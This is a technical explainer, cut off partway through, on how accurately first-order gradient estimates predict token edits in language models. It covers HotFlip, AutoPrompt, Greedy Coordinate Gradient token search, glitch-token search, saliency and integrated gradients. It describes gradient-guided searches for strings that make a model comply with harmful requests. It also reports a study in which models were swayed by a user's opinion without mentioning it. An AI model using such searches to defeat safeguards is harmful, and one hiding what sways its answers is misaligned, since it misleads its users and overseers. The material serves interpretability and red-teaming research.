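# How reliable first-order gradient estimates are for discrete tokens in interpretability and red-teaming

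## Tokens, gradients and the first-order estimate

A first-order gradient estimate predicts how much a model's output would change if its input changed. It uses the slope of the output at the current input, without running the model on the new input. Researchers who study language models use such estimates to guess what would happen if they swapped one word of a text for another. They do this in interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its output, and in red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses. A slope describes the effect of very small changes, but words can only be swapped whole, so the accuracy of the estimates for real edits has to be measured. This accuracy matters for AI safety because some claims about what a model will or won't do rest on the estimates.

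### From text to a single number

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the previous words by assigning a probability to every candidate. In practice the units are tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each model has a fixed list of them called its vocabulary. Meta's Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 entries, according to the chapter *Transformers* in the textbook's 2025 draft.

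A network computes with numbers, so each token first becomes a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by a large table, the embedding matrix, selects the row that represents the token at the model's input, called its embedding. Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* examines a small model whose table has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers each. The layers above the table would accept any 768 numbers, but only 50,257 points in that space correspond to tokens, and the gaps between those points make gradients hard to use on text.

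The layers turn the embeddings into a logit for every token in the vocabulary, a raw score for how well that token would fit next. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The loss measures prediction error as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct next token, averaged over the text. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and a probability of one half gives about 0.69.

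Computing the loss from the tokens in this way is called a forward pass. A backward pass starts from the loss and applies the chain rule layer by layer to compute the derivative of the loss with respect to every number along the way, including every number in each token's embedding. A list of these derivatives is called a gradient. Training uses the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside the network. Estimates for token edits keep the parameters fixed and use the gradient with respect to the input embeddings. The loss can be replaced by any other single number the model produces, such as one logit or the probability of a refusal.

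### The estimate for one replaced token

Suppose a text has token u at some position and a researcher wants to know what token v would do there. Write e_u and e_v for the two embeddings, and g for the gradient of the loss at that position's embedding. Hold the rest of the text fixed, so that the loss L depends only on the embedding at this position. A Taylor expansion, the standard way of approximating a function near a known point, gives for a step d:

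L(e_u + d) = L(e_u) + d · g + terms that grow with the square of the step

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write the same expansion for any object inside a model, whether an embedding, a neuron or a parameter. For a token replacement the step has to be d = e_v − e_u, since that is what carries one embedding into the other. Dropping the squared and higher terms leaves the first-order estimate:

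predicted change = (e_v − e_u) · g

The dot means: multiply the matching entries and add up the results.

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers and the gradient is g = (0.5, −1). Raising the first number by 0.01 would raise the loss by about 0.005, and raising the second by the same amount would lower it by about 0.01. If e_u = (1, 0) and e_v = (0, 1), the step from e_u to e_v is (−1, 1), and the predicted change in loss from the swap is −1 × 0.5 + 1 × (−1) = −1.5.

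The measured effect is the change the researcher finds by making the edit and running the model again. It could be −1.5, −0.6 or +2 without contradicting the calculation. The estimate mainly leaves out curvature, meaning how fast the gradient changes between e_u and e_v, and replacing a whole token is a large step in embedding space.

Some papers write the formula in terms of one-hot vectors. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) gives it as the derivative with respect to v's entry in the one-hot vector minus the derivative with respect to u's entry. This is the same quantity because, by the chain rule, the derivative for any token's entry is that token's embedding dotted with g. In the example, the derivatives are 0.5 for u and −1 for v, so the difference is again −1.5.

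The term containing u is the same for every candidate at a position, so it isn't needed to rank candidates there. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) omits it when searching for trigger words that make a model carry out a task, such as judging whether a film review is positive. The term must be included when comparing candidates across positions, because each position has its own u and g.

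### What the estimate saves

If a text has 20 tokens and the model's vocabulary has 32,000, each position has 31,999 possible replacements. Testing every single-token replacement therefore takes about 640,000 forward passes, and testing every two-token replacement would take about 195 billion.

One forward pass and one backward pass give g for all 20 positions. The remaining 640,000 dot products take little compute. Shin and colleagues point out that the dot products for one position take as many multiplications as the model's final step from internal vector to logits.

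The gradient estimate saves less computation for deletions, because a text of N tokens has only N single-token deletions, which can be tested directly with N forward passes. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) replaces those N passes with one backward pass to score how much each token of an answer adds to the rating from a reward model (a model trained to grade answers). The saving is worthwhile over long answers and a whole training run, but for a single 20-token prompt, a researcher could measure the effect of every deletion by running the model 20 times.

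### HotFlip and the five uses

The idea entered language processing with *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), a method for fooling text classifiers. Its main target was a network that sorted news stories into four topics and read them one character at a time, so each "token" was a character. *HotFlip* represents changing letter a to letter b as a vector with −1 in a's place and +1 in b's place, and takes the dot product of that vector with the gradient. It treats an insertion or deletion as a series of flips, since all the later letters of the word shift by one. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" moves a story about Soweto from "World" at 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" at 95%.

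Ebrahimi and colleagues reported how often the finished edits fooled the classifier, but not how closely the first-order estimate matched the measured effect of individual flips. That accuracy hardly mattered for their purpose.

Others soon applied the formula to the embeddings of whole tokens instead of letters. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), for example, uses it to search for short phrases that mislead a model on many inputs. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) still uses the formula in nearly its original form, with credit to HotFlip, to choose the token swaps in a model's written reasoning that would most harm a second model trained on that text.

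Five uses of first-order estimates matter here, and they differ in what changes and in what the honest alternative would cost.

- A saliency score is a number given to each input token for its importance to an output, and a gradient can supply the scores for a whole text at once.
- Steering pushes a model's output in a chosen direction by adding a vector to its internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes) while it runs, and gradients can help to choose where and what to add.
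- Attribution patching is the first-order estimate of what activation patching would measure, and activation patching means replacing one internal activation with its value from another prompt and recording the change in output.
- Token search looks for a token sequence that raises or lowers a chosen score of the model, for instance a string that gets it to comply with a harmful request, and the gradient narrows down which tokens to try.
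- An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less, where the alternative is to train the model again.

### Five meanings of "reliable"

Descriptions of gradient estimates as "accurate" or "unreliable" can mean quite different things in different papers. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the swap worked out above is candidate C of five for the same position, and the aim is to lower the loss as far as possible.

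| Candidate | First-order estimate | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| A | −3.0 | −0.4 |
| B | −2.5 | −0.9 |
| C | −1.5 | −0.6 |
| D | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| E | +0.5 | +0.2 |

These estimates all have the right sign, but they are too large by a factor of 2.5 to 10, so they are unsuitable when the size of the change in loss matters. Predicting the sign is an easier test, and its results are sometimes misleading. If nine out of ten swaps raise the loss, predicting that every swap raises it gets 90% of the signs right without using a gradient.

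The estimates rank A first when it should be third, but they place D and E correctly. Errors that add the same amount to every estimate, or multiply every estimate by the same positive factor, don't change the ranking. *DataDignity* (2026) relies on this in a method for tracing an answer back to training documents. It estimates how much mixing a little of each document's vector into the model's internal state would change the answer's log-probability, and it drops a term that is the same for every document. According to the paper, the remaining score is good enough as long as the mixing weight is small enough to keep higher-order terms from dominating the ranking.

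Choosing A, the token with the best estimate, lowers the loss by 0.4. Running the model on each of the top three tokens and keeping the best one finds B, which lowers the loss by 0.9. Most token searches use a shortlist in this way. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020) reruns the model on the gradient's top 50 tokens because the approximation is imperfect, and reports that a shortlist of at least 10 is critical to strong results. This suggests that the gradient's first choice is not usually the best one.

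Three statistics turn up again and again in comparisons of estimated and measured effects:

- Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the points lie along some straight line. The line may have any slope, so estimates that are all exactly ten times too large still score a perfect 1. The table scores 0.79.
- Spearman correlation is the same calculation on the ranks instead of the values, so it tests order alone. The table scores 0.70.
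- R² is the share of the variation in the measured effects that the predictions account for. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than predicting the average effect every time.

Researchers compute R² in two ways that can give very different results. Some compare the raw estimates with the measured effects, in which case R² can be negative; it is about −14 for the five estimates in the table. Others first fit a straight line through the points, which corrects for errors of scale. R² is then the square of the Pearson correlation, which is 0.62 for the same estimates.

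None of the three directly tests the estimate on the top few candidates. A correlation over a 32,000-token vocabulary mostly reflects the thousands of middling candidates that no search would try. It can be high when the order among the top 50 is close to random, and low when most of the top 50 are good candidates.

In the last sense, an estimate is reliable if it is useful for the compute it takes, and this standard can be very low. With a shortlist of 50 tokens at each of 20 positions, a search takes 1,000 forward passes, while testing every token would take 640,000. A random shortlist of 50 would include the best token at a position once in 640 tries. A gradient whose shortlist included it once in 20 tries would be 32 times better than chance, which would be useful to an attacker even though it missed the best token 19 times out of 20. Zhang and colleagues similarly describe gradients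 inside a model as a quick screen to run before the more compute-intensive interventions that measure an effect.

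## Why the estimate fails when one token replaces another

A first-order estimate assumes that the loss keeps changing at its starting rate all the way from the old token's embedding to the new one's. This assumption causes errors because embeddings are far apart and language models are not close to linear between them. A model's output can stay almost flat near each of two tokens and change sharply somewhere in between.

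### The terms that the estimate drops

For a step d from the embedding e_u, the Taylor expansion with its next term written out is:

L(e_u + d) − L(e_u) = d · g + ½ dᵀHd + R

The first term on the right is the first-order estimate. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that records how fast each entry of the gradient changes as each entry of the embedding changes. The product dᵀHd is the curvature in the direction of the edit times the squared length of the step. R is whatever remains. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, apply the same expansion to a model's internal activations and give a limit for R:

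|R| ≤ L₃‖d‖³ / 6

Here ‖d‖ is the length of the step, and L₃ is a constant that limits how fast the curvature itself changes along the path.

Doubling the length of the step doubles the first-order estimate, quadruples the quadratic term (½ dᵀHd) if H stays the same, and multiplies the bound on R by eight. So the error tends to grow faster than the estimate. For a step of fixed length, the quadratic error is proportional to the curvature along the step, and the estimate is exact if the function is linear.

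The limit applies to real models. Zhang and Wang point out that softmax and the usual smooth activation functions meet its conditions, as do normalisation layers whose input has some variance. But L₃ can be large, in which case the limit guarantees very little. H also describes the whole network between the embedding and the output, so it can't be determined from a single component.

### An example where the ranking reverses

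Let f = tanh(a) + 0.5b. The tanh function rises from −1 to 1, steeply around zero and hardly at all beyond about 2 on either side. At a = 3, the slope of f is 0.0099 with respect to a and 0.5 with respect to b. Edit A moves a from 3 to −1, and edit B lowers b by 0.4.

| Edit | First-order estimate | Estimate with the quadratic term | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.04 | −0.20 | −1.76 |
| B | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

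According to the gradient, B matters five times as much as A. In truth A matters almost nine times as much as B.

Halfway along A's path, at a = 1, f has fallen by only 0.23. It falls the other 1.52 between a = 1 and a = −1, where the curve is steep. Multiplying the average slope over the whole path, 0.44, by the step of −4 gives the true change exactly. The first-order estimate instead uses the slope at the starting point, which is about 45 times smaller than the average.

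Adding the quadratic term improves the estimate only slightly, because the curvature at a = 3 is tiny too. The term contributes −0.16 and leaves a remainder of −1.56. The third derivative of tanh reaches 2 in size along the path, so the formula for R only guarantees a remainder smaller than about 21. For a step of 0.1 from the same point, the first-order estimate is −0.00099 and the true change is −0.00109, an error of about 10%.

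Researchers call a function saturated where it is flat like this. A small gradient there can mean that the input doesn't matter, or that it matters a great deal but only when it changes a lot.

### Why estimates for two edits do not add up

At the point (0, 0), the function f = x₁x₂ has slope x₂ = 0 with respect to x₁ and slope x₁ = 0 with respect to x₂. Changing either input alone to 1 leaves the output at 0, so both first-order estimates are exact. Changing both inputs to 1 raises the output to 1, but the estimates add up to 0.

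The Hessian here has zeros on its diagonal and ones off it, so the quadratic term for the step (1, 1) equals 1, which is the whole missing amount. The off-diagonal entries describe how changing one input alters the slope for the other. Experiments that edit one token at a time can't reveal these entries, even if the researcher reruns the model for each edit instead of using gradients.

Such interactions are common in ordinary language. "Not good" is negative. Replacing "not" with "very" makes it positive, and so does replacing "good" with "bad". Making both replacements gives "very bad", which is negative, although adding their separate effects would predict an even more positive phrase.

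*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) defines an interaction as a joint effect that differs from the sum of the individual effects. Measuring every interaction takes a lot of compute because, as Zhang and Wang note, the number of second-order calculations for n components grows with n².

### How far apart embeddings are

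In *LLaCO*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied eight pretrained models, including versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. For each model, they compared the input embeddings of 4,096 sampled tokens with those of the rest of the vocabulary. In every model, more than 94% of the pairs were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity between −0.1 and 0.1. The average cosine similarity between a token and its closest neighbour ranged from 0.23 to 0.49 across the models.

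These cosines determine the length of a token edit. If two embeddings both have length r, the distance between them is r√(2 − 2 × cosine). Two tokens at right angles are 1.41r apart, so a typical replacement moves the embedding by more than its own length. The closest neighbour is about 1.24r away in Qwen3, 1.15r in Llama 3.1 and 1.0r in Moonlight, the model with the most similar neighbours. The distance is below r only when the cosine is above 0.5, and a Llama 3.1 token has on average only 0.2 such candidates.

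Assuming equal lengths is fair for most tokens. *Lost in Interpolation* (2026) plots the length of every embedding in a model against the token's frequency and finds almost no trend, so the embeddings lie close to the surface of a sphere. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) shows that distances between vocabulary items cluster around a typical value in the Pythia and OPT models, though its plot for Mistral has a second peak. Where distances cluster like this, discarding the most distant candidates barely shortens the average step.

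The error in a first-order estimate depends on how nonlinear the network is as well as on the distance between the embeddings. A linear model would give exact estimates at any distance, so 1.41r isn't necessarily too long.

### Sources of curvature in a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that alternate between attention layers, which move information between positions, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, showed where the curvature in these networks comes from by freezing the attention weights, the scaling factors in the normalisation layers and the nonlinear part of the activation functions at their values for a given text. The rest of the network was then a linear function of the embeddings, and it reproduced the model's output vector with a relative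 error of about one in a million. The ordinary gradient, multiplied by the same embeddings, did not reproduce the output.

So in the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models that Golden tested, these three kinds of operation account for nearly all of the nonlinearity. But the frozen version can't replace a first-order estimate, because it matches the model only at the exact text for which Golden computed it, and editing a token changes all the frozen values.

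An attention layer computes a score for every position, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. With only two positions, the weight on the first is ½ + ½ tanh(s/2), where s is the first score minus the second, so the tanh example applies directly. At a = 3, s is 6 and the first position gets 99.8% of the weight. Edit A changes s to −2 and cuts the weight to 12%, but the gradient predicts a cut to only 97.8%. *AtP* (2024) likewise describes a linear approximation of attention as particularly poor when the change starts or ends in a saturated region.

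Attention weights can also hide an influence when they are far from 0 and 1. In an example from Edin and colleagues, three positions have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. Suppressing either of the first two scores moves its weight to the other position, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. Suppressing both moves the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0. Edin and colleagues prove that the gradients of such scores approach zero. The same should happen when a text mentions an important fact twice. Deleting both mentions changes the answer, even though deleting only one may do almost nothing.

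**Normalisation.** Before each attention or feed-forward layer, a typical model rescales the vector at every position to a standard size, so changing one entry rescales all the others. In a simplified case, dividing the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8). Setting the 4 to zero before dividing gives (1, 0), so the second entry falls by 0.8. The gradient predicts a fall of only 0.29, because for small changes the rescaling cancels much of the effect. Edin and colleagues give the same explanation for why gradients underestimate the importance of components.

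**Gated activations.** The feed-forward layers of many models use the function Swish(x) = x · sigmoid(x), where the sigmoid is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Swish is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to x for large positive ones, so it works like a gate that opens gradually. Its slope at x = −5 is about −0.027. If x moves from −5 to 2, the first-order estimate of the change in Swish is −0.19, but the true change is +1.80, so the estimate has the wrong sign.

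Llama models then multiply the gate by a second signal that comes from the same input, and products like this cause their own errors. Edin and colleagues illustrate this error with an attention score, which is the product of a query and a key. With an input of X = 3, a query of 4X = 12 and a key of 5X = 15, the product is 180. Setting X to zero lowers the product by 180, but the gradient predicts a drop of 360. The gradient adds up the effect of changing each factor while the other stays at its full value, so the estimate counts the same loss twice.

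Measuring a probability instead of a logit adds another source of saturation. The gradient of a probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), as *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) points out. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. If a model is already 99% certain to refuse a request, nearly every edit will therefore appear to have little effect when judged by its gradient. Measuring the logit removes this factor, but the saturation inside the network remains.

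### What happens between two tokens

The tanh example matters in practice only if real models also respond unevenly along the path from one token to another. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) tested something close to this, using pairs of prompts that differ only in their last token, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". After the model's first layer, they replaced the activation at the last position with a blend of the two prompts' activations. They moved the blend from one prompt to the other over 50 evenly spaced values and recorded how far the model's final activation had moved from its starting point.

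For dissimilar pairs in Qwen2-0.5B, the output barely changed near either end and jumped in the middle. The logit difference between the two prompts' top predictions followed a similar curve. For similar pairs, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate.

Janiak and colleagues then ran 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts through models with up to 7 billion parameters. The jump became sharper with model size and with training, while untrained models responded almost linearly. This suggests that curvature increases as models learn, which would make first-order estimates less reliable. The evidence is limited, because the paths start after the first layer instead of at the embeddings, the models are small by today's standards, and the Gemma models were an exception. The contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was also weaker in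 larger Qwen2 models.

If the same pattern holds at the embeddings, the gradient at a real token is usually taken on one of the flat stretches. It would then underestimate the effect of most large changes, and its direction would depend more on small variations within the stretch than on the jump beyond it.

The slope at a token also depends on how the model behaves at points close to that token, where it isn't directly trained. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) replaced a word in a prompt with a blend of the embeddings for "apples" and "bananas". When they asked Llama 3 whether the blend was red, the answer changed smoothly from yes to no as the blend moved from "apples" to "bananas". When they asked for its most common colour, "green" became the top answer partway, although it is the top answer for neither fruit. The probability of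 "green" rises and then falls along the path, so a straight-line estimate from "apples" can't match it.

Marro and colleagues point out that training never included most of these points between tokens, so it is surprising that the model's answers there make sense at all. But even if the output changes smoothly from one token to the other, it may not change linearly, as a first-order estimate assumes it does.

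A straight line between two embeddings also leaves the region where tokens lie. The midpoint of two perpendicular vectors of equal length is only 0.71 times as long as either. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports milder shortening in LLaDA-8B, a model that generates text by filling in masked positions. The paper blends the mask token's embedding half and half with a weighted average of the embeddings of the four likeliest tokens. At 99.4% of positions, the blend was shorter than both vectors that went into it.

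### Why small changes to pixels are easier to predict

Much of the confidence in gradients comes from research on image classifiers, where attackers make changes too small for people to notice. A common limit is 4/255 of the brightness range per pixel. If pixel values are typically around half the range, a change of that size is about 3% as long as the image vector. Replacing a token typically changes its embedding by 141% of the embedding's length, which is 45 times larger in relative terms. If the curvature were comparable, the quadratic error would be about 2,000 times larger. This is not a measured ratio, and image and language models differ in curvature too.

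Small steps are also enough for an image attacker. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) reports that a normally trained classifier's accuracy fell from 84% to zero when each pixel could change by just 1/255. To make a larger change, the attacker can take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each, since every image along the way is still a valid input. If a text attacker moves a tenth of the way from one embedding to another, the resulting vector doesn't correspond to any text.

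*Functional Homotopy* (Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) draws the same contrast for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a widely used token search. It proves that the replacement with the best gradient score is the best choice for the linear approximation of the loss. If that replacement performs badly when the model is run, the error comes from the approximation.

Short steps don't guarantee accuracy, however. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) searched for the largest first-order error within 8/255 of each image in a set of small photographs, using networks trained on attacked images. When the training attacks took one or two gradient steps, the largest error in the loss was around 10, or a factor of about 22,000 in the probability of the correct answer. When they took four or more steps, it was around 0.1. The distance was the same in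 both cases, and the errors differed because the two kinds of training produced different curvature.

### When the estimate should work

The estimate should be most accurate for replacements between similar tokens, and the near-linear path from "mist" to "dust" supports this. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses the same idea to search for glitch tokens, which make a model malfunction. For example, the model may fail to repeat the token when asked. From each starting token, the search uses the first-order estimate to predict which of the 32 nearest tokens would make the model most uncertain. It found fewer glitch tokens with a wider neighbourhood, and far fewer when it covered the whole vocabulary.

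Wu and colleagues attribute the decline to the Taylor approximation, but they measured how many glitch tokens they found, not how accurate the estimates were. Earlier work found that glitch tokens cluster together in embedding space, so a search that stays near one glitch token may find others even with poor estimates. The 32 neighbours are also probably not all close. Jia and colleagues report that a Llama 3.1 token has on average fewer than two candidates with a cosine similarity above 0.3, so most of an ordinary token's 32 nearest neighbours would be almost as far away as a random token.

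A researcher can avoid saturation at the output by measuring a logit instead of a probability. Saturation inside the network is harder to avoid, but a researcher can treat a near-zero estimate as inconclusive until a rerun confirms it. Even for long steps, the slope is often somewhat informative. In a search for prompts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside a model, *ADAPT* (2026) found a disproportionate share of the helpful replacements among the tokens with the best gradient scores, though the gradient missed many others.

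Finally, the estimate is meant for one edit at a time. After accepting an edit, a search can compute a new gradient from the edited text. This takes one more forward and backward pass and accounts for how the first edit changed the slopes for the remaining edits. Recomputing the gradient still won't help the search find a pair of edits that only work together. In the x₁x₂ example, each edit alone has an estimated and true effect of zero, so a search that accepts only improvements would never make the first edit.

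## Saliency scores as predictions of what deleting a token does

A saliency map shows a text with each token coloured by its score. If a model classifies a film review as negative and "dull" is the darkest word in the map, most readers will conclude that the model would score the review as less negative without it. Anyone who can run the model can test this prediction by deleting "dull" and running the model again.

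Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, write the measured effect of such a deletion as a leave-one-out score:

effect of part i = log p(response | whole text) − log p(response | text without part i)

A positive value means that the response becomes less likely when part i is missing. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) uses the same kind of comparison as ground truth, for example by removing "Hint: B" from a question and checking whether the model's answer changes. Gradient-based saliency scores at best approximate the effect of deleting part i, and most of them estimate the effect of a different edit.

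### Four scores and the edits they describe

Let g_i be the gradient of the output with respect to the embedding e_i of token i. A saliency method has to turn this vector into a single number.

The simplest saliency score is the gradient norm, ‖g_i‖. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this norm gives the largest change in the output that a small step of fixed size could cause. That step is in the most sensitive direction, where there is usually no token. The norm is also never negative, so it can't show whether deleting the token would raise or lower the output.

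The **gradient × input** score is e_i · g_i, which Zhang and colleagues list next to the gradient norm as a standard measure of a token's influence. It is the first-order estimate of how the output changes when e_i is replaced with a zero vector, with the sign reversed so that a positive score predicts a drop in the output. No real token has the zero vector as its embedding. Zeroing a token also differs from deleting it, because a zeroed token still occupies a position and can still receive attention, while deletion moves every later token one position earlier.

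SmoothGrad averages the gradient over n copies of the input, each with random noise added, according to the formula in *GrAInS* (2025), a paper on steering. The average describes the effect of a small step from a typical point near the token. This helps if the gradient at the token itself is unusual, but the researcher must choose how much noise to add.

**Integrated gradients.** This method starts from a baseline, an artificial input that stands for missing information. It averages the gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the actual input and multiplies the average by the distance travelled. *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the formula for each entry of the input:

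IG = (x − x′) × average of ∂f/∂x along the path from x′ to x

Here x is the actual value and x′ is the baseline value. A token's score is the sum over the entries of its embedding.

The function f = tanh(a) + 0.5b from the previous section shows how much these scores can differ. At a = 3 the slope with respect to a is 0.0099, so gradient × input for a is 0.03. Suppose SmoothGrad's noise moves a to 2 half the time and to 4 the other half. The average slope is then 0.036, and multiplying it by a = 3 gives 0.11. Integrated gradients with a baseline of a = 0 gives 0.995, which is exactly how much f would fall if a were set to 0.

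None of these numbers predicts the 1.76 drop in f when a moves from 3 to −1. Gradient × input misses the drop because f is saturated at a = 3. Integrated gradients avoids that problem, but it measures only the change from the baseline. It would give 1.76 if the baseline were −1, but then the researcher would have to choose the edit before computing the score.

### What the scores add up to

Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, which means that the scores of all the inputs add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the output for the actual input and the output for the baseline. By the chain rule, the rate at which f changes at each point on the path is each input's slope times its distance from the baseline, summed over all inputs. Integrating that rate over the whole path gives the total change. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic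 markers* (2025) advises choosing a baseline with an output close to zero, so that the scores add up to approximately the output itself.

Completeness means that the scores for a text's tokens add up to the change in output when every token is replaced at once, but it doesn't determine each token's share. Integrated gradients moves all the tokens towards the baseline together, whereas a leave-one-out test removes one token and keeps the rest. Two small functions, each with two inputs, show the difference. An input is 1 if its token is present and 0 if it is missing, and both tokens are present at the start.

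| Function | Gradient × input, each token | Integrated gradients, each token | Drop from removing one | Drop from removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The first function's output requires both tokens, while the second's requires only one, as when a text contains the answer to a question twice. Integrated gradients gives every token 0.5 in both cases, although deleting either token removes the whole output in the first case and changes nothing in the second. Gradient × input predicts these single deletions correctly because each function is linear in each input when the other is held fixed. Integrated gradients accounts for curvature along the path, but it also divides joint effects between tokens, so it can predict single deletions less accurately than gradient × input.

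### Choosing a baseline for text

In an image, a black picture is a fairly natural baseline. Language models have no obvious equivalent, and researchers have tried several:

- *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) fills the baseline with padding tokens, which normally only make short texts up to a standard length. It also measures the effect of replacing one token at a time with padding, so its two methods share an endpoint but reach it differently.
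- *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses the token that marks the end of a sequence and calls it neutral. That is debatable, since the marker tells a model that the text is over.
- *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* considers mask tokens, padding tokens and the mean of all input embeddings for a classifier built on the model RoBERTa.

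*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) has a better reason for its choice of the mask token. Its model was trained to generate text by filling in masked positions, so the mask token was common in training and the model treats it as an absence of information. Left-to-right models have no such token, and the paper notes that they never learned to treat zeros or padding that way.

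The choice of baseline can also hide tokens that matter. A token identical to its baseline scores exactly zero, however important it is, because nothing changes between the two. With an end-of-sequence baseline, this applies to any end-of-sequence marker in the prompt. The scores from each baseline correctly describe a different change, and for ordinary chat models none of these changes is a deletion.

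### Integrated gradients and measured effects inside a model

In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) compared integrated gradients with measured effects while studying how a user's opinion can sway a model that never mentions that opinion. They showed two small open-weight models, Gemma-4-E4B-it and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, accounts of ethical conflicts and asked whether each account's author was in the wrong. One version of each prompt also contained the sentence "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think."

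This suggestion lowered Gemma's accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% and DeepSeek's from 72.3% to 62.5%. Im and colleagues then searched 500 responses from each model for open references to the suggestion and found 4 by Gemma and 113 by DeepSeek, though the keyword search may have missed some.

To find where the suggestion acted, they held a written response fixed and compared the model's next-token probabilities under the two prompts. They trained a small network, the edit module, to move the probabilities under one prompt towards those under the other by adding a vector to the model's activation after a middle layer, at every position. In DeepSeek, the edits closed 47.8% of the gap, measured as KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ).

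Im and colleagues then used integrated gradients, with 16 steps from no edits to the full edits, to score each position's edit by its share in closing the gap. To measure the effect directly, they set the edit at one position to zero, kept all the others and reran the later layers. They did this at ten positions per response, the five with the largest scores and five chosen at random.

| Ranking of the edits | Gemma, median Spearman correlation with measured effect | DeepSeek, median Spearman correlation with measured effect |
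|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Size of the edit alone | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| RelP | 0.18 | 0.16 |

The gradients clearly added information beyond the size of the edit, though less so for DeepSeek. RelP, a gradient method with modified rules for the backward pass, used only the slope at zero edit here. Its low correlations suggest that averaging along the path helped, but the modified rules may also have lowered them.

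The choice of positions makes these correlations hard to interpret. Suppose the five high-scoring edits all have larger effects than the five random ones, but the scores don't predict the order within either group. If all the scores are positive, the expected Spearman correlation is still 0.76. Correlations of 0.58 and 0.68 are therefore possible even if the scores can be used to identify a few important positions but not to rank them. When Im and colleagues included every position, in ten responses per model, the correlation fell. They suspect that most positions have scores so close to zero that noise determines their order.

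All of these results are for edits in the middle of the network, not input tokens. Only the later layers lie between such an edit and the output, so fewer layers can add curvature. The path also has a natural baseline, the unmodified model. Both differences should make effects easier to predict than at the input.

Im and colleagues used the scores to form a hypothesis, but did not base their conclusion on them. Many high scores fell on the question at the end of the prompt and on filler such as line breaks and indentation. In Gemma, 29.5% of the four-space indents were among the top 5% of scores, the same share as for the word "wrong". From this pattern, they hypothesized that the models carry the suggestion forward at these positions, where it shapes the wording of the reasoning and sometimes the answer.

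They tested the hypothesis by activation patching in the original model, without the edit module. Replacing the activations at the question and filler positions with those from the other prompt closed 16.2% of the gap in Gemma and 19.3% in DeepSeek. Across the patches they tried, the effect was about 2.3 to 8.1 times that of patching the same number of random positions. These positions therefore carry only part of the suggestion's influence, but patching measured that part directly, so the gradients were needed only to choose which positions to test.

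### Tests on input tokens

Deletion tests became important during a dispute about attention weights, which many researchers had read as explanations of a model's output. Jain and Wallace showed in 2019 that attention weights often correlate weakly with other measures of importance, and that very different weights can lead to similar predictions (recounted in Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026, *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*). Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year that whether attention explains a model's output depends on how one defines an explanation and tests it. When attention and gradients disagree, a leave-one-out test can show which is wrong about the effect of deleting a token.

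Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, ran such tests on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models had to judge film reviews (IMDb), judge single sentences from reviews (SST2) and answer yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ). In the deletion test, Huang and Chan removed the tokens with the highest scores first, 5% of the text at a time, and recorded how often the model's answer changed. A good ranking changes it early. In the insertion test they added tokens back in the same order, so a good ranking restores the original answer early and gives a low figure. These are the averages over the three tasks:

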